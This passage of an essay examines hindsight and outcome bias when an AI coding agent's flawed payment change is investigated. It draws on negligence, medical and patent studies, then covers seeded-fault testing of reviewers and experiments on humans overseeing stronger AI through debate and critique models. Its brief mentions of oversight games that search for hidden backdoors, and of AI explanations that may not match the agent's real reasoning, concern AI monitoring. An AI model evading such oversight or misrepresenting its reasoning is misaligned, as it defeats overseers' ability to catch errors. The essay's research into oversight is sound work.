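Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a negligence decision with a numerical threshold. They played 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording, with slides, about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million. Learned Hand, the judge in *The T.J. Hooper*, set out a formula in 1947 under which reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less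 than the loss multiplied by its probability. Under this formula, the students had to decide only whether the yearly probability of a flood was above 10%.

One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood, and 6 of 25 would have hired the operator. Another group heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 15 of 26 held the city liable for not hiring one. A third group heard the trial evidence too, but the judge also reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. In that group, 14 of 25 held the city liable, so the warning made practically no difference.

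The planners may have been wrong. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. That suggests a risk below 10%, but nobody had seen a winter with the bridge in place. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred, and that a trial may invite blame more than a planning hearing does. Even so, the city had to decide with only the information the planners had, and a majority of the jurors condemned a choice that three quarters of the planners had made.

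Participants who favoured the precaution put the risk at 15.85% on average among planners and 17.78% among jurors, while those who opposed it put it at 7.03% and 6.53%. Another difficulty, then, is that some participants may have reached a verdict first and chosen a probability on the side of 10% that supported it. Investigators with a threshold of 0.5 could do the same, by writing down a catch rate of 0.6 because the engineer seemed careless. A numerical threshold gives little protection if the catch rate is itself a guess.

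### One anaesthetic, two outcomes

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked experts about the quality of care instead of the chance of harm. They took 21 cases of injury related to anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. Then 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the study's purpose, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge.

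The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a permanent injury replaced a temporary one, and rose by 28 points when a temporary injury replaced a permanent one. Severity had a significant effect in 15 of the 21 pairs.

This is outcome bias, and it can occur without hindsight bias. An anaesthesiologist could judge correctly that nobody would have foreseen a permanent injury and still think worse of the care because the injury was permanent. The raters showed this bias even though they were experts judging care in their own specialty. They could not justify their ratings by arguing that worse injuries tend to follow worse care, because the researchers had invented one of the two outcomes in every pair.

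### Inventions that look obvious afterwards

Mandel, who considers the legal test for obviousness indeterminate, has also tested how people apply it. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) based two scenarios on real patents. One was for a baseball marked with the finger positions for different pitches, so that players could learn without a coach. The other was for a plastic fishing lure with salt mixed in to make it taste salty. Participants read roughly one page on the prior art and the problem, and some also read the solution. All then said whether a person of ordinary skill would have found a solution obvious.

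While *KSR* was before the Supreme Court, Mandel also tested the Federal Circuit's rule requiring a suggestion to combine earlier designs. In *Patently Non-Obvious II*, he used two versions of a scenario, one with an explicit suggestion. The table gives the share of participants who thought a solution was obvious. The figures for the baseball and the lure come from Lunney and Johnson's *Not So Obvious after All* (2012), and the others from 271 Patent Blog's *Experimenting With KSR v. Teleflex* (2006).

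| Scenario | Not shown the invention | Shown the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Marked baseball | 24% | 76% |
| Salted lure | 23% | 59% |
| Combination, no explicit suggestion | 42% | 71% |
| Combination, explicit suggestion | 49% | 85% |

In the later experiment, adding an explicit suggestion, which patent law treats as important, raised the share by only 7 points among people who had not seen the invention. Seeing the invention raised it by 29 points or more, even though jurors are supposed to ignore that knowledge.

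Instructions did not reduce the bias in either experiment. In the first, Mandel told some participants to disregard the inventor's solution and the fact that one had been found, but they showed the same bias. In the second, neither the suggestion rule nor the four inquiries from *Graham* made a significant difference. Participants who saw an invention and called it obvious were also more confident than those who judged without seeing it, according to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006). This is a problem for any inquiry that gives more weight to confident experts.

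Technical training may slightly reduce hindsight bias. Mandel concluded that judges are as prone to the bias as jurors and that patent examiners are a little less so. *A Nonobvious Comparison*, Mandel's later comparison of real decisions by the patent office and the courts, found only tentative evidence that technically trained people show less of it.

### Is the difference really a bias?

Lunney and Johnson dispute Mandel's results. They argue that he asked the two groups different questions. People who had not seen the invention had to say whether *a* solution was obvious, which also required them to judge whether one existed, while people who had seen it judged one particular solution. They also argue that a page of background is far less than a court would hear about false starts or how the earlier designs fit together. With so little to go on, participants might reasonably treat the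 invention itself as information about how hard the problem was.

Lunney and Johnson's most fundamental objection is that a difference between two groups does not show which group was wrong. Both patents had gone to court, and in each case the judges split two to two on whether the invention was obvious. Lunney and Johnson suggest that 76% and 59% may be closer to the truth than 24% and 23%, but they acknowledge that real verdicts are a questionable standard because those verdicts reflect the courts' existing beliefs about hindsight.

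They also ran their own experiment, about a cheap toothbrush that would clean between teeth as well as floss and behind them as well as an ultrasonic brush. Among students who had not seen the solution, 48% thought a solution would be obvious, compared with 70% of those who had seen it. A third group saw four proposed solutions and learned that only one was real, but not which one, and 38% called the real one obvious. A fourth group wrote down their own ideas before seeing the same four, and 58% called the real one obvious.

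Lunney and Johnson interpret the last result as a sign that hindsight corrects another error. They argue that lay people overrate the difficulty of technical problems, and that either seeing the answer or working on the problem brings them closer to a skilled person's view. But the experiment is too small to show which group the fourth one resembled. The third and fourth groups had fifty people each, and the reported p-values imply that the others were about the same size. With groups of that size, the fourth group's 58% is not clearly different from either the 48% among those who judged without the answer (p is about 0.4) or the 70% among those who judged with it (p is about 0.3).

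The four-solution result is more useful, and it supports hiding which case is real. When participants knew that somebody had solved the problem but could not tell which solution was real, the increase from 48% to 70% disappeared. But their answers depended heavily on the order of the solutions. In the third group, 90% called the first solution on the list obvious, compared with 38% for the second, 16% for the third and 6% for the fourth. Anyone who hides a real case among others should therefore vary the order.

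The objection that the right answer can't be observed applies less to a reviewer standard than to a patent ruling. Lunney and Johnson define the right result in patent law as the one that gives inventors the best incentives, which nobody can observe. A catch rate can be observed, because it measures how often reviewers notice a problem under stated conditions. If investigators who know about an accident estimate a higher rate than competent engineers achieve without knowing about it, the investigators are wrong. Fischhoff similarly compared participants' guesses about other people with what those people had actually known.

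Lunney and Johnson are right that Mandel's questionnaire treated two different questions as equivalent, but an inquiry can make the same mistake. The engineer had to decide whether anything was wrong with 400 lines of code. The investigators already have the flaw in front of them, so they face the much narrower question of whether those particular lines are wrong.

### What an outcome can teach

Investigators shouldn't ignore outcomes altogether. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that a bad outcome can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision, and proposes a way for courts to decide how much weight it deserves. Suppose that one in five reviews at the payment company is careless, and that a careless review is three times as likely as a careful one to let a serious flaw through. After an accident, the probability that the review was careless rises from 20% to 43%:

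0.2 × 3 / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

This inference is sound for an investigator who knows nothing else about the review. It becomes much weaker once the investigator has a detailed record of what the engineer did, because the accident is only indirect evidence of what the record shows directly. Caplan's anaesthesiologists had a description of the care and still let the outcome change their ratings.

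The accident is also weak evidence in the engineer's favour. A trained person examined the flaw for forty minutes and missed it, and that single observation suggests a low catch rate. An investigator who uses the outcome as evidence of carelessness should also count the miss as evidence that the flaw was hard to see.

A company will also learn things from the accident that are unrelated to blame, such as that both data centres can take charge of the same payments, and it should rewrite its tests at once to reflect them. Hindsight bias begins when someone assumes that the engineer already knew this in March. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his early research, Fischhoff describes trying to separate the bias from "genuine learning". Part of his inspiration was Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor, which examined how people came to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing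 signals that had been buried in noise before the attack.

### How well patent law's safeguards work

The most basic safeguard is a cutoff date, which courts tell themselves to think back to. The date determines which knowledge judges should exclude, but it doesn't give them a way to forget it. Lunney and Johnson find an example in *Graham*, the plough case. When Graham invented his arrangement, nobody fully understood why it worked better than earlier ones. During the lawsuit, his lawyer suggested that it let the plough's shank flex along its whole length. The Supreme Court warned against reading the invention into the prior art, but in the same opinion it reasoned that a skilled person, "given the fact" that this flexing was useful, would have seen at once what to do.

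General warnings have a poor record too. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warning people has no discernible effect. Conklin thinks that earlier experiments gave the warning too late, after jurors had heard the case. He warned participants before they read anything, and they put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for those who had no warning. He tested 132 people online with two short cases. Every group knew about the injury, so his result shows that an early warning can lower estimates, but not whether it brings them closer to what people would have said without that knowledge. In the earlier research Conklin reviews, one unusually blunt instruction did work. It told jurors in an audit case that using later information against the auditor was "inappropriate and unfair".

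The suggestion test goes further than a warning because it requires evidence of a reason to combine earlier designs. Mandel's mock jurors ignored the rule, but judges must give written reasons, so the rule may have restrained them more. When patent owners lost infringement suits between the 1940s and 1982, obviousness was the reason in about 65% of cases. Under the Federal Circuit, the figure averaged less than 15% from 1984 to 2001 and fell below 5% in 2005. It rose to nearly 20% after *KSR*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the rigid form of the test. Lunney and Johnson attribute the decline partly to the Federal Circuit's fear of hindsight and partly to its more favourable view of patents.

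These figures suggest that a strict evidence rule can overcorrect, though they can't isolate the test's effect. The rule may also have been less rigid in practice than its critics thought. 271 Patent Blog (2006) describes a study by Cotropia of three years of Federal Circuit rulings that inventions were not obvious. Only four seemed to ignore implicit reasons for combining earlier designs, including the one in *KSR*. Mandel wanted to keep the test because the bias is proven and the harm from overcorrecting is not. An equivalent rule for code review would protect reviewers well, but it would excuse them for missing every new kind of flaw, including those that are easy to spot.

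Examiners at the European Patent Office try to limit hindsight bias by reasoning in a set order. Under the problem-solution approach, they choose the closest prior art and work out what technical problem the invention solves compared with it. They then ask whether the skilled person facing that problem would have arrived at the invention. 271 Patent Blog (2006) likens this to the approach that reduced the bias in Mandel's research, which starts from the prior art and the problem instead of the invention.

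The resemblance is only partial, because a European examiner has already read the application. The examiner chooses both the starting point and the problem knowing what the invention is, so critics say the method builds in hindsight. The Federal Circuit made a similar criticism in a 1998 case about knitting machines, holding that "defining the problem in terms of its solution reveals improper hindsight". European examiners are supposed to state the problem without hinting at the answer, but they can't choose a starting point as if they didn't know the invention. Mandel's scenarios had the same weakness, because someone who knew the invention had decided which prior art to include.

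The same thing would happen if an inquiry asked whether a competent engineer would have noticed the duplicate payments when reviewing how two data centres handle a retried payment. Nearly everyone would say yes, because the question reveals where the problem is. A fair version would ask only whether the change was safe to release.

Patent law's objective evidence consists of facts about how other people fared. If many able people wanted a solution for years and failed to find one, it probably wasn't obvious. In 1897, a federal appeals court upheld a patent on a sewing-machine part that looked very simple. The court noted that manufacturers had employed a "great army of mechanics" for twenty years without any of them thinking of it, and that one company had since put it in more than nine million machines. Lunney and Johnson consider such evidence a sufficient answer to the fear of hindsight,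 and they add that some of it, such as commercial success, is itself hindsight, so courts both require and forbid hindsight. Mandel found that such evidence did not remove the bias in his experiments, so it may be good evidence that jurors don't use well.

For reviewers, the counterpart is a record of who else looked at the flawed work. Suppose three other engineers had also reviewed the payment code, each independently. If the true catch rate were 0.5, all four reviewers would miss the flaw only about 6% of the time, so four misses would suggest a lower rate. This inference is valid only for people who were looking for faults, which excludes engineers who opened the file in the following weeks to change a log message.

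Mandel's preferred remedy is to split the decision. The jury would hear about the prior art and the problem, decide whether a solution was obvious, and only then see the invention. According to 271 Patent Blog, this cannot work when a judge hears the case alone, but juries heard more than 70% of patent trials at the time. Mandel later proposed splitting the decision in the patent office too. He calls these two procedures the only known ways to eliminate hindsight bias.

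Split trials in other areas of law have had mixed results. Defendants win more often in them, which could mean less bias or just less sympathy for the injured. Conklin points out that jurors will usually guess that something went wrong, since otherwise there would be no trial, and that an injured plaintiff may have to testify in the first stage. Witnesses may also have to appear twice. An inquiry into a software failure can avoid several of these problems, because the people judging the code don't have to meet anyone affected, and the file they review can include changes that did no harm.

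### Flaws that are hard to find and easy to confirm

Hindsight bias probably gets worse when a stronger AI system finds the flaw and explains it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, it is easier to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 than to find the two factors starting from 8,051. Similarly, an investigator can follow a model's one-paragraph account of the double payments in a minute and may assume the flaw was just as easy to find.

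This remains an inference because no direct test of AI explanations supports it, but some related findings point the same way. Conklin cites a 2006 experiment by Roese and colleagues in which computer-animated reconstructions of an accident produced more than twice as much hindsight bias as text and a diagram. Like an animation, a clear causal explanation leads the reader straight to the outcome and leaves out everything that seemed equally important beforehand. A medical expert who knows that a patient had a tumour also knows where to look on the X-ray, and Conklin reports that such an expert is more likely to say that a radiologist should have spotted it.

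A model's speed also removes a clue to how obscure a flaw was. When a team of engineers spends three weeks tracing an outage, they learn firsthand that the flaw was hard to find, and their effort gives the reviewer some objective evidence of that. A model that finds the cause in a minute leaves no such record. The model has usually also been told that customers paid twice, which the engineer did not know.

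The effect should be strongest for flaws with short explanations. If a model's account of a bad drug programme is forty pages long and no expert can follow it, investigators won't feel that anyone should have known. They might even excuse a reviewer who missed something simple, because the explanation made it look difficult. A model could also counteract the bias by reporting what else it considered. If it had listed 60 suspicious places in the code before it was told about the accident, and ranked the real flaw 41st, investigators would have a better idea of how hard the flaw was for the engineer to find.

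### An inquiry that begins without the outcome

Caplan's matched cases, Mandel's split trials and the four toothbrushes suggest that an inquiry could show the code to competent people who do not know what happened, and collect their judgments before telling them. Nobody appears to have tested such a procedure on an AI incident, so the details below adapt that research to the payment company.

The company first freezes the record as it stood when the engineer approved the change. The record includes the 400 lines and the surrounding code, the test results, the agent's summary, the company's guidance for reviewers and the tools available in March. One person, who knows the outcome and will not judge the engineer, assembles the record and removes everything written later. That person must not shorten it. If the agent left a 3,000-line log and assumed on line 1,870 that only one data centre would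 be active, an extract containing that line would reveal the answer. Fresh reviewers should get the whole log if the engineer could have opened it, and none of it otherwise.

Investigators can ask an AI agent to explain itself, but once they mention the double payments, its explanation will probably centre on them. A fluent explanation may also differ from whatever led the agent to write the code. The explanation can help engineers repair the system, but it should stay out of the frozen record, as should any analysis by a newer model. The company must also note which version of the agent and of each review tool was in use, since it may not be able to run them later.

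The payment change then goes into a set with harmless ones. A reviewer might receive six changes of similar size and risk from the same month, in random order, with forty minutes for each. The harmless changes keep reviewers from assuming that every file contains a disaster, an assumption Conklin sees as the weakness of split trials. They also reveal false alarms, but a change that has caused no trouble may still contain a dormant flaw, so somebody should examine the objections to it before dismissing them.

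The reviewers should match the competent reviewer the inquiry has already defined, and they should not have heard about the incident. Such people may be hard to find when 60,000 customers have complained in public. The company can remove names, recruit engineers from elsewhere, and ask everyone afterwards whether they recognised the code. If the failure is very famous, there may be no suitable reviewers who haven't heard about it.

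Each reviewer writes down any faults, where they are, how serious they seem, and whether to approve the change. The inquiry locks these answers before it reveals anything. A reviewer who writes that the retry code "looks complicated" hasn't caught the flaw, and someone should decide in advance how specific an objection has to be to count. Otherwise investigators who know the answer will read it into vague remarks, and the scoring will be subject to hindsight bias.

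The quality of the engineer's work should be judged separately, because outcome bias can affect that judgment. Another group of reviewers could rate the work from an account of the forty minutes, including what the engineer opened, ran and asked, without learning what happened afterwards. To follow Caplan's design more closely, the inquiry could also tell some of these reviewers that the change caused a trivial error. If their ratings differed sharply from those of reviewers who read about the 60,000 double charges, the difference would be a measure of outcome bias in the inquiry.

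Suppose that 6 of 20 blinded reviewers (30%) flag the flaw. After learning about the accident, the same 20 people estimate on average that 60% of their colleagues would have caught it. If the threshold for blaming the engineer is 50%, the inquiry would blame the engineer based on the later estimate but not based on the blinded reviews. It should use the blinded result, though a sample of 20 leaves that result uncertain. Once the reviewers understand the flaw, they can still help by suggesting a test or a checklist question that would have exposed it.

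Blinded reviewers may look harder than an engineer does in ordinary work, because they know their answers are being studied. That would inflate their catch rate and make the procedure too harsh on the engineer, though probably less so than an inquiry that starts with the explanation. A company could reduce this problem by sending a random sample of its agent's approved changes to a second engineer in the same week, as part of normal work, and sealing the answers. If one of those changes later failed, the inquiry would already have an opinion from someone who could not have known the outcome.

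## Measuring what competent reviewers catch

An inquiry that shows the payment code to fresh reviewers measures the catch rate for only one fault, after it has done damage. A company can measure the catch rate for many faults before anyone is harmed by deliberately planting them in the work its reviewers check. Researchers have tested medical journals' reviewers this way since at least the 1990s, and on average the reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Results for people who check AI systems' work are newer and more mixed.

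### Planting faults

Suppose the payment company wants to know how well engineers review its agent's changes. It recruits 20 engineers who fit its description of a competent reviewer and prepares 40 changes, 10 of which contain a seeded fault (one planted to test whether reviewers find it). The person who plants the faults confirms that each one causes a failure, imitates the style of the surrounding code, and takes no part in the review. Every engineer reviews the changes in random order, with the same tools and 40 minutes per change. The company then counts how many engineers flag each fault.

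As in a blinded inquiry, the company must decide in advance what counts as flagging. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude models as reviewers of software patches that looked plausible but were wrong. At its high effort setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, but it named the defect in 16 of those reviews. Those 16 count as catches if flagging means noticing the defect, but not if it means rejecting the patch. Rejections matter more to a company that wants to stop bad releases, but the 16 reviews are also relevant to an inquiry into whether a flaw was visible.

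The company must also count false alarms. Say one engineer flags nine of the ten faulty changes and 20 of the 30 sound ones, while a colleague flags six of the faulty changes and two of the sound ones. If one real change in a hundred is faulty, then in every thousand changes the first engineer would catch nine faults and raise 660 false alarms, while the colleague would catch six and raise 66. One simple combined score is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives the first engineer 0.23, the colleague 0.53, and someone who flags everything zero. This score weights the two rates equally, though they rarely matter equally, so the company should also report them separately.

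Some false alarms are debatable. In the patch experiment, most of them concerned behaviour that the official fix shared, so scoring them all as mistakes may penalise reviewers for noticing problems that the person who wrote the answer key missed.

The number of faults matters as well as the number of reviewers. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four set-ups for AI code review on the same eight cases, and an apparent difference in how well they found planted defects disappeared after a correction for findings that came from the same case. With only eight cases, if one set-up beats another in five and ties in the other three, the probability of a result at least that lopsided by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which just misses the usual 5% limit. Likewise, a study in which twenty engineers review a single fault provides a lot of evidence about that fault but very little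 about faults in general.

Faults also differ in what a reviewer must know to see them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of several short Python functions and found that AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The hardest bugs broke conventions that the code did not reveal. For example, one function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had passed their limits, although either should have been enough. A reviewer who knows nothing about aviation would see an ordinary condition. An overall catch rate therefore depends on the mix of faults the tester planted.

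### What journal reviewers miss

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. No reviewer spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*.

The experiment's main purpose was to test anonymity. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed how many weaknesses they found. Hiding the names did roughly halve the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection, so reviewers' verdicts can change without a significant change in how many weaknesses they find. One group did not know it was in a study, and detection did not differ significantly there either. That is mildly reassuring for blinded incident reviews, where reviewers may look harder because they know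 about the test.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They sent each reviewer the same three papers over the course of the study, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the major errors. Individual reviewers varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

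Reviewers most often found biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more, so these counts may understate what reviewers could find if an editor asked for a complete list. But that doesn't explain the results for reviewers who didn't reject the papers, because they found fewer errors.

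Both experiments used actual journal reviewers, and nothing in the papers exceeded human understanding. Yet a major error that about 30% of reviewers catch falls well below a 50% threshold, so a reviewer standard would excuse everyone who missed it. Editors, and readers who trust a journal because it uses peer review, probably expect a competent reviewer to find most major errors, but hardly anyone in these experiments did.

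Short training courses did little to close the gap. Schroter's had only a slight effect, and a review of ten studies by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. A structured tool seems to help more. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial completed an online training module, then used a tool covering nine aspects of a trial report. They judged 6.39 of the nine correctly on average, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual review process and the 4.5 expected from tossing a coin for each aspect. Both missing an inadequate passage and calling a sound one inadequate counted as errors. But reviewers using the tool were shown where to look, which nobody can do for a fault of an unfamiliar kind.

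Reviewers seem to do no better on errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. *Data integrity in Prosthodontics* also describes a concern that reviewers without statistical training delay sound research by raising spurious objections.

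The reviewers in the recent experiments with planted software bugs were AI models, so those experiments provide no comparable human baseline. The payment company would have to measure what its own engineers catch, and it has no good reason to assume they would do better than the doctors.

### Twenty engineers, two verdicts

Suppose one of the company's seeded faults is an error in how the code rounds refunds, and 3 of the 20 engineers flag it. The catch rate is 15%, but a different 20 engineers might have produced a different figure. The 95% confidence interval, which reflects this uncertainty, runs from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate were below 3%, three or more catches would happen less than one time in forty, and so would three or fewer if it were above 38%.

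The company then gives the code to another 20 engineers with the same training, who also get forty minutes but have an AI review tool. Seventeen flag the fault, a catch rate of 85%, with an interval from about 62% to 97%. At a threshold of 50%, an engineer who missed the fault is to blame if the standard assumes the AI tool, but not if it assumes only an editor. Chance can't explain the difference, because the two intervals lie entirely on opposite sides of the threshold.

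Catch rates closer to the threshold require many more reviewers. With 6 of 20 blinded reviewers flagging the double payments in the earlier example, the interval would run from 12% to 54%, so the true rate could be above 50%. With 30 of 100, it would run from 21% to 40%. To distinguish a true rate of 45% from a threshold of 50%, the company would need nearly 400 engineers, more than most inquiries could recruit.

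Somebody therefore has to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. An inquiry that might end an engineer's career could require the whole interval to lie above the threshold before blaming anyone. A company deciding whether to deploy the agent should rely on its reviewers only if the lower end of the interval is high enough. With 17 catches out of 20, it could plan on a catch rate of 62%, the lower end, but not on the observed 85%.

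Adding reviewers can also reverse the verdict. If five engineers each have an independent 15% chance of catching the rounding error, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. But colleagues' chances are rarely independent. They have similar training and use the same tools, and the later reviewers may know that the first has already approved the change. In an extreme case, everyone on 15% of teams recognises rounding errors and nobody on the other teams does. Five engineers from one team would then catch the error 15% of the time, as often as one engineer would.

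An average catch rate can mislead in the same way even if the engineers are independent. Suppose each engineer has a 30% chance of catching any fault in one half of a set and no chance of catching those in the other half, so the average catch rate is 15%. Five engineers would catch 83% of the first half and none of the second, or about 42% of all the faults, instead of the 56% that the simple formula gives for a 15% catch rate. Catch rates in Schroter's experiment also varied between errors, so extra reviewers there would probably also have added less than the formula predicts.

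### Doctors checking AI

In the refund example, the AI tool points out a fault in somebody else's work. When the AI makes the error, it can make the human reviewer perform worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

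Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Because the researchers had planted the wrong suggestions, 45.5% and 19.8% are in effect catch rates. They don't measure missed tumours, since a radiologist can choose the wrong category and still order the right test. They also don't show how the same radiologists would have done without any suggestion. But even with a correct suggestion, very experienced radiologists chose the wrong category for about one mammogram in six.

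In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), family doctors reviewed AI-written replies to patients' messages, including some replies that contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the erroneous replies on average. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, they sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, while 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Asking overseers how confident they are is therefore no substitute for measuring how many errors they catch.

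Human review works much better for some tasks. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. A doctor who dictated a note presumably remembers what it should say, but a doctor who reads an AI's reply to a patient has to work out the right answer. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

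### People judging a stronger adviser

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to help people find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It was an early critique model. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) explains that such models write assessments of possible flaws so that people can evaluate complex work better. More recent experiments have tested whether people can use a model's help to judge that model's own answers.

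In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned an AI model, and then revised their answers. The model correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, still below the model's 75%.

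Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight here, because someone who copied the model every time would have scored 75% without catching a single error. A better measure is how often participants caught the model's errors. Each participant faced one question on which the model was wrong, and they ended up with the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases, a catch rate of 37.5%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. Participants found the right answer by exposing contradictions or piecing together information in only 40 cases, or 21% of the 192. The reported totals also imply that they failed to back the model's answer about 18% of the time when it was right. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the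 model had got wrong.

A second experiment gave people more time and money. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about twenty minutes researching online. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Those with the suggestions scored 73%, and those without them scored 74%. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong, probably because they found support for some of its claims and took that as support for its conclusion.

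Ten other people did the research without AI and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, while another two scored 50% and 58%. An investigator who relied on only one of the top two would greatly overestimate what a competent reviewer can do.

Debate is a more elaborate form of help, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested it on 507 people who judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 played either both debaters or a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer, whether or not it was true. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject.

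| Help that people received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate and both kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. Group discussion did not, as participants who talked to one another after a debate went from 63.0% correct to 62.2%. These results favour collecting reviewers' answers independently, as voting does, because discussion lets one person's mistake spread.

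Still, guessing would be right half the time. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate alone, too few for 57.6% to be clearly better than chance. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs but did not make people reliable judges. Participants had some sense of when they were right. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. An organisation could therefore let reviewers decline to decide when they are unsure, as an auditor can disclaim an opinion. Choosing between two stated claims is also easier than reviewing code, because the debaters have already told the judge what they disagree about.

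### A widening gap

People working with an AI contribute most when they know things it doesn't. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone, which suggested that they had learned to cross-examine it. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people who had longer conversations about factual questions were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the success could have come from people simply answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy helps less as models learn more of what people know.

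Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, fits this explanation. People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Persuasion may make this worse. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with a single adviser when it was stronger, so they were wrong more often when it argued for the wrong answer.

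The most systematic evidence about the size of the gap comes from AI judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games, including debates and a search for hidden backdoors in code. They rated the players with Elo scores, which chess uses to predict who will win. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), overseers succeeded less often in every game as the other side grew stronger, and debate worked best for a given gap in ratings. In the debates, a more capable judge did better, while a more capable opponent made little difference. But as Recchia and colleagues point out, the questions did not get harder, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

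AI judges are also uncertain stand-ins for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate gave weaker models no comparable benefit in most settings, so human catch rates may fall faster or more slowly than those of the models in the games. The human experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all weaker than current models. If the general pattern holds, a reviewer's catch rate on an old model's errors will probably overstate their catch rate on its successor's, so a company should measure it again after each major upgrade.

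### Testing overseers without their tools

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes that organisations periodically measure what share of deliberately planted faults each overseer catches unaided. The proposal is part of a framework for software that AI systems write, defend and test. Ghanem has not tested it, but much of the reasoning comes from older research on automation, which found that people who supervise reliable machines stop checking carefully and lose the skills they need when the machine fails.

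Seeding would solve much of the problem regulators face in verifying oversight under the AI Act. In the earlier example, ten real errors took twenty months to appear. If the organisation plants 20 errors in one month and requires the overseer to stop at least 15, an overseer who stops 90% of errors will fail about 1% of the time, and one who stops half will pass about 2% of the time. The organisation also knows about every planted error the overseer missed. It must remove the planted errors before they affect anyone.

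Testing engineers without the AI tools they use every day is useful because a tool may share a blind spot with the coding agent, leaving the engineer's own ability as the only protection. A company could test engineers both with and without the tool. If a team catches 85% of faults with the tool and 15% without it, the company is relying almost entirely on the tool and should find out which faults the tool misses.

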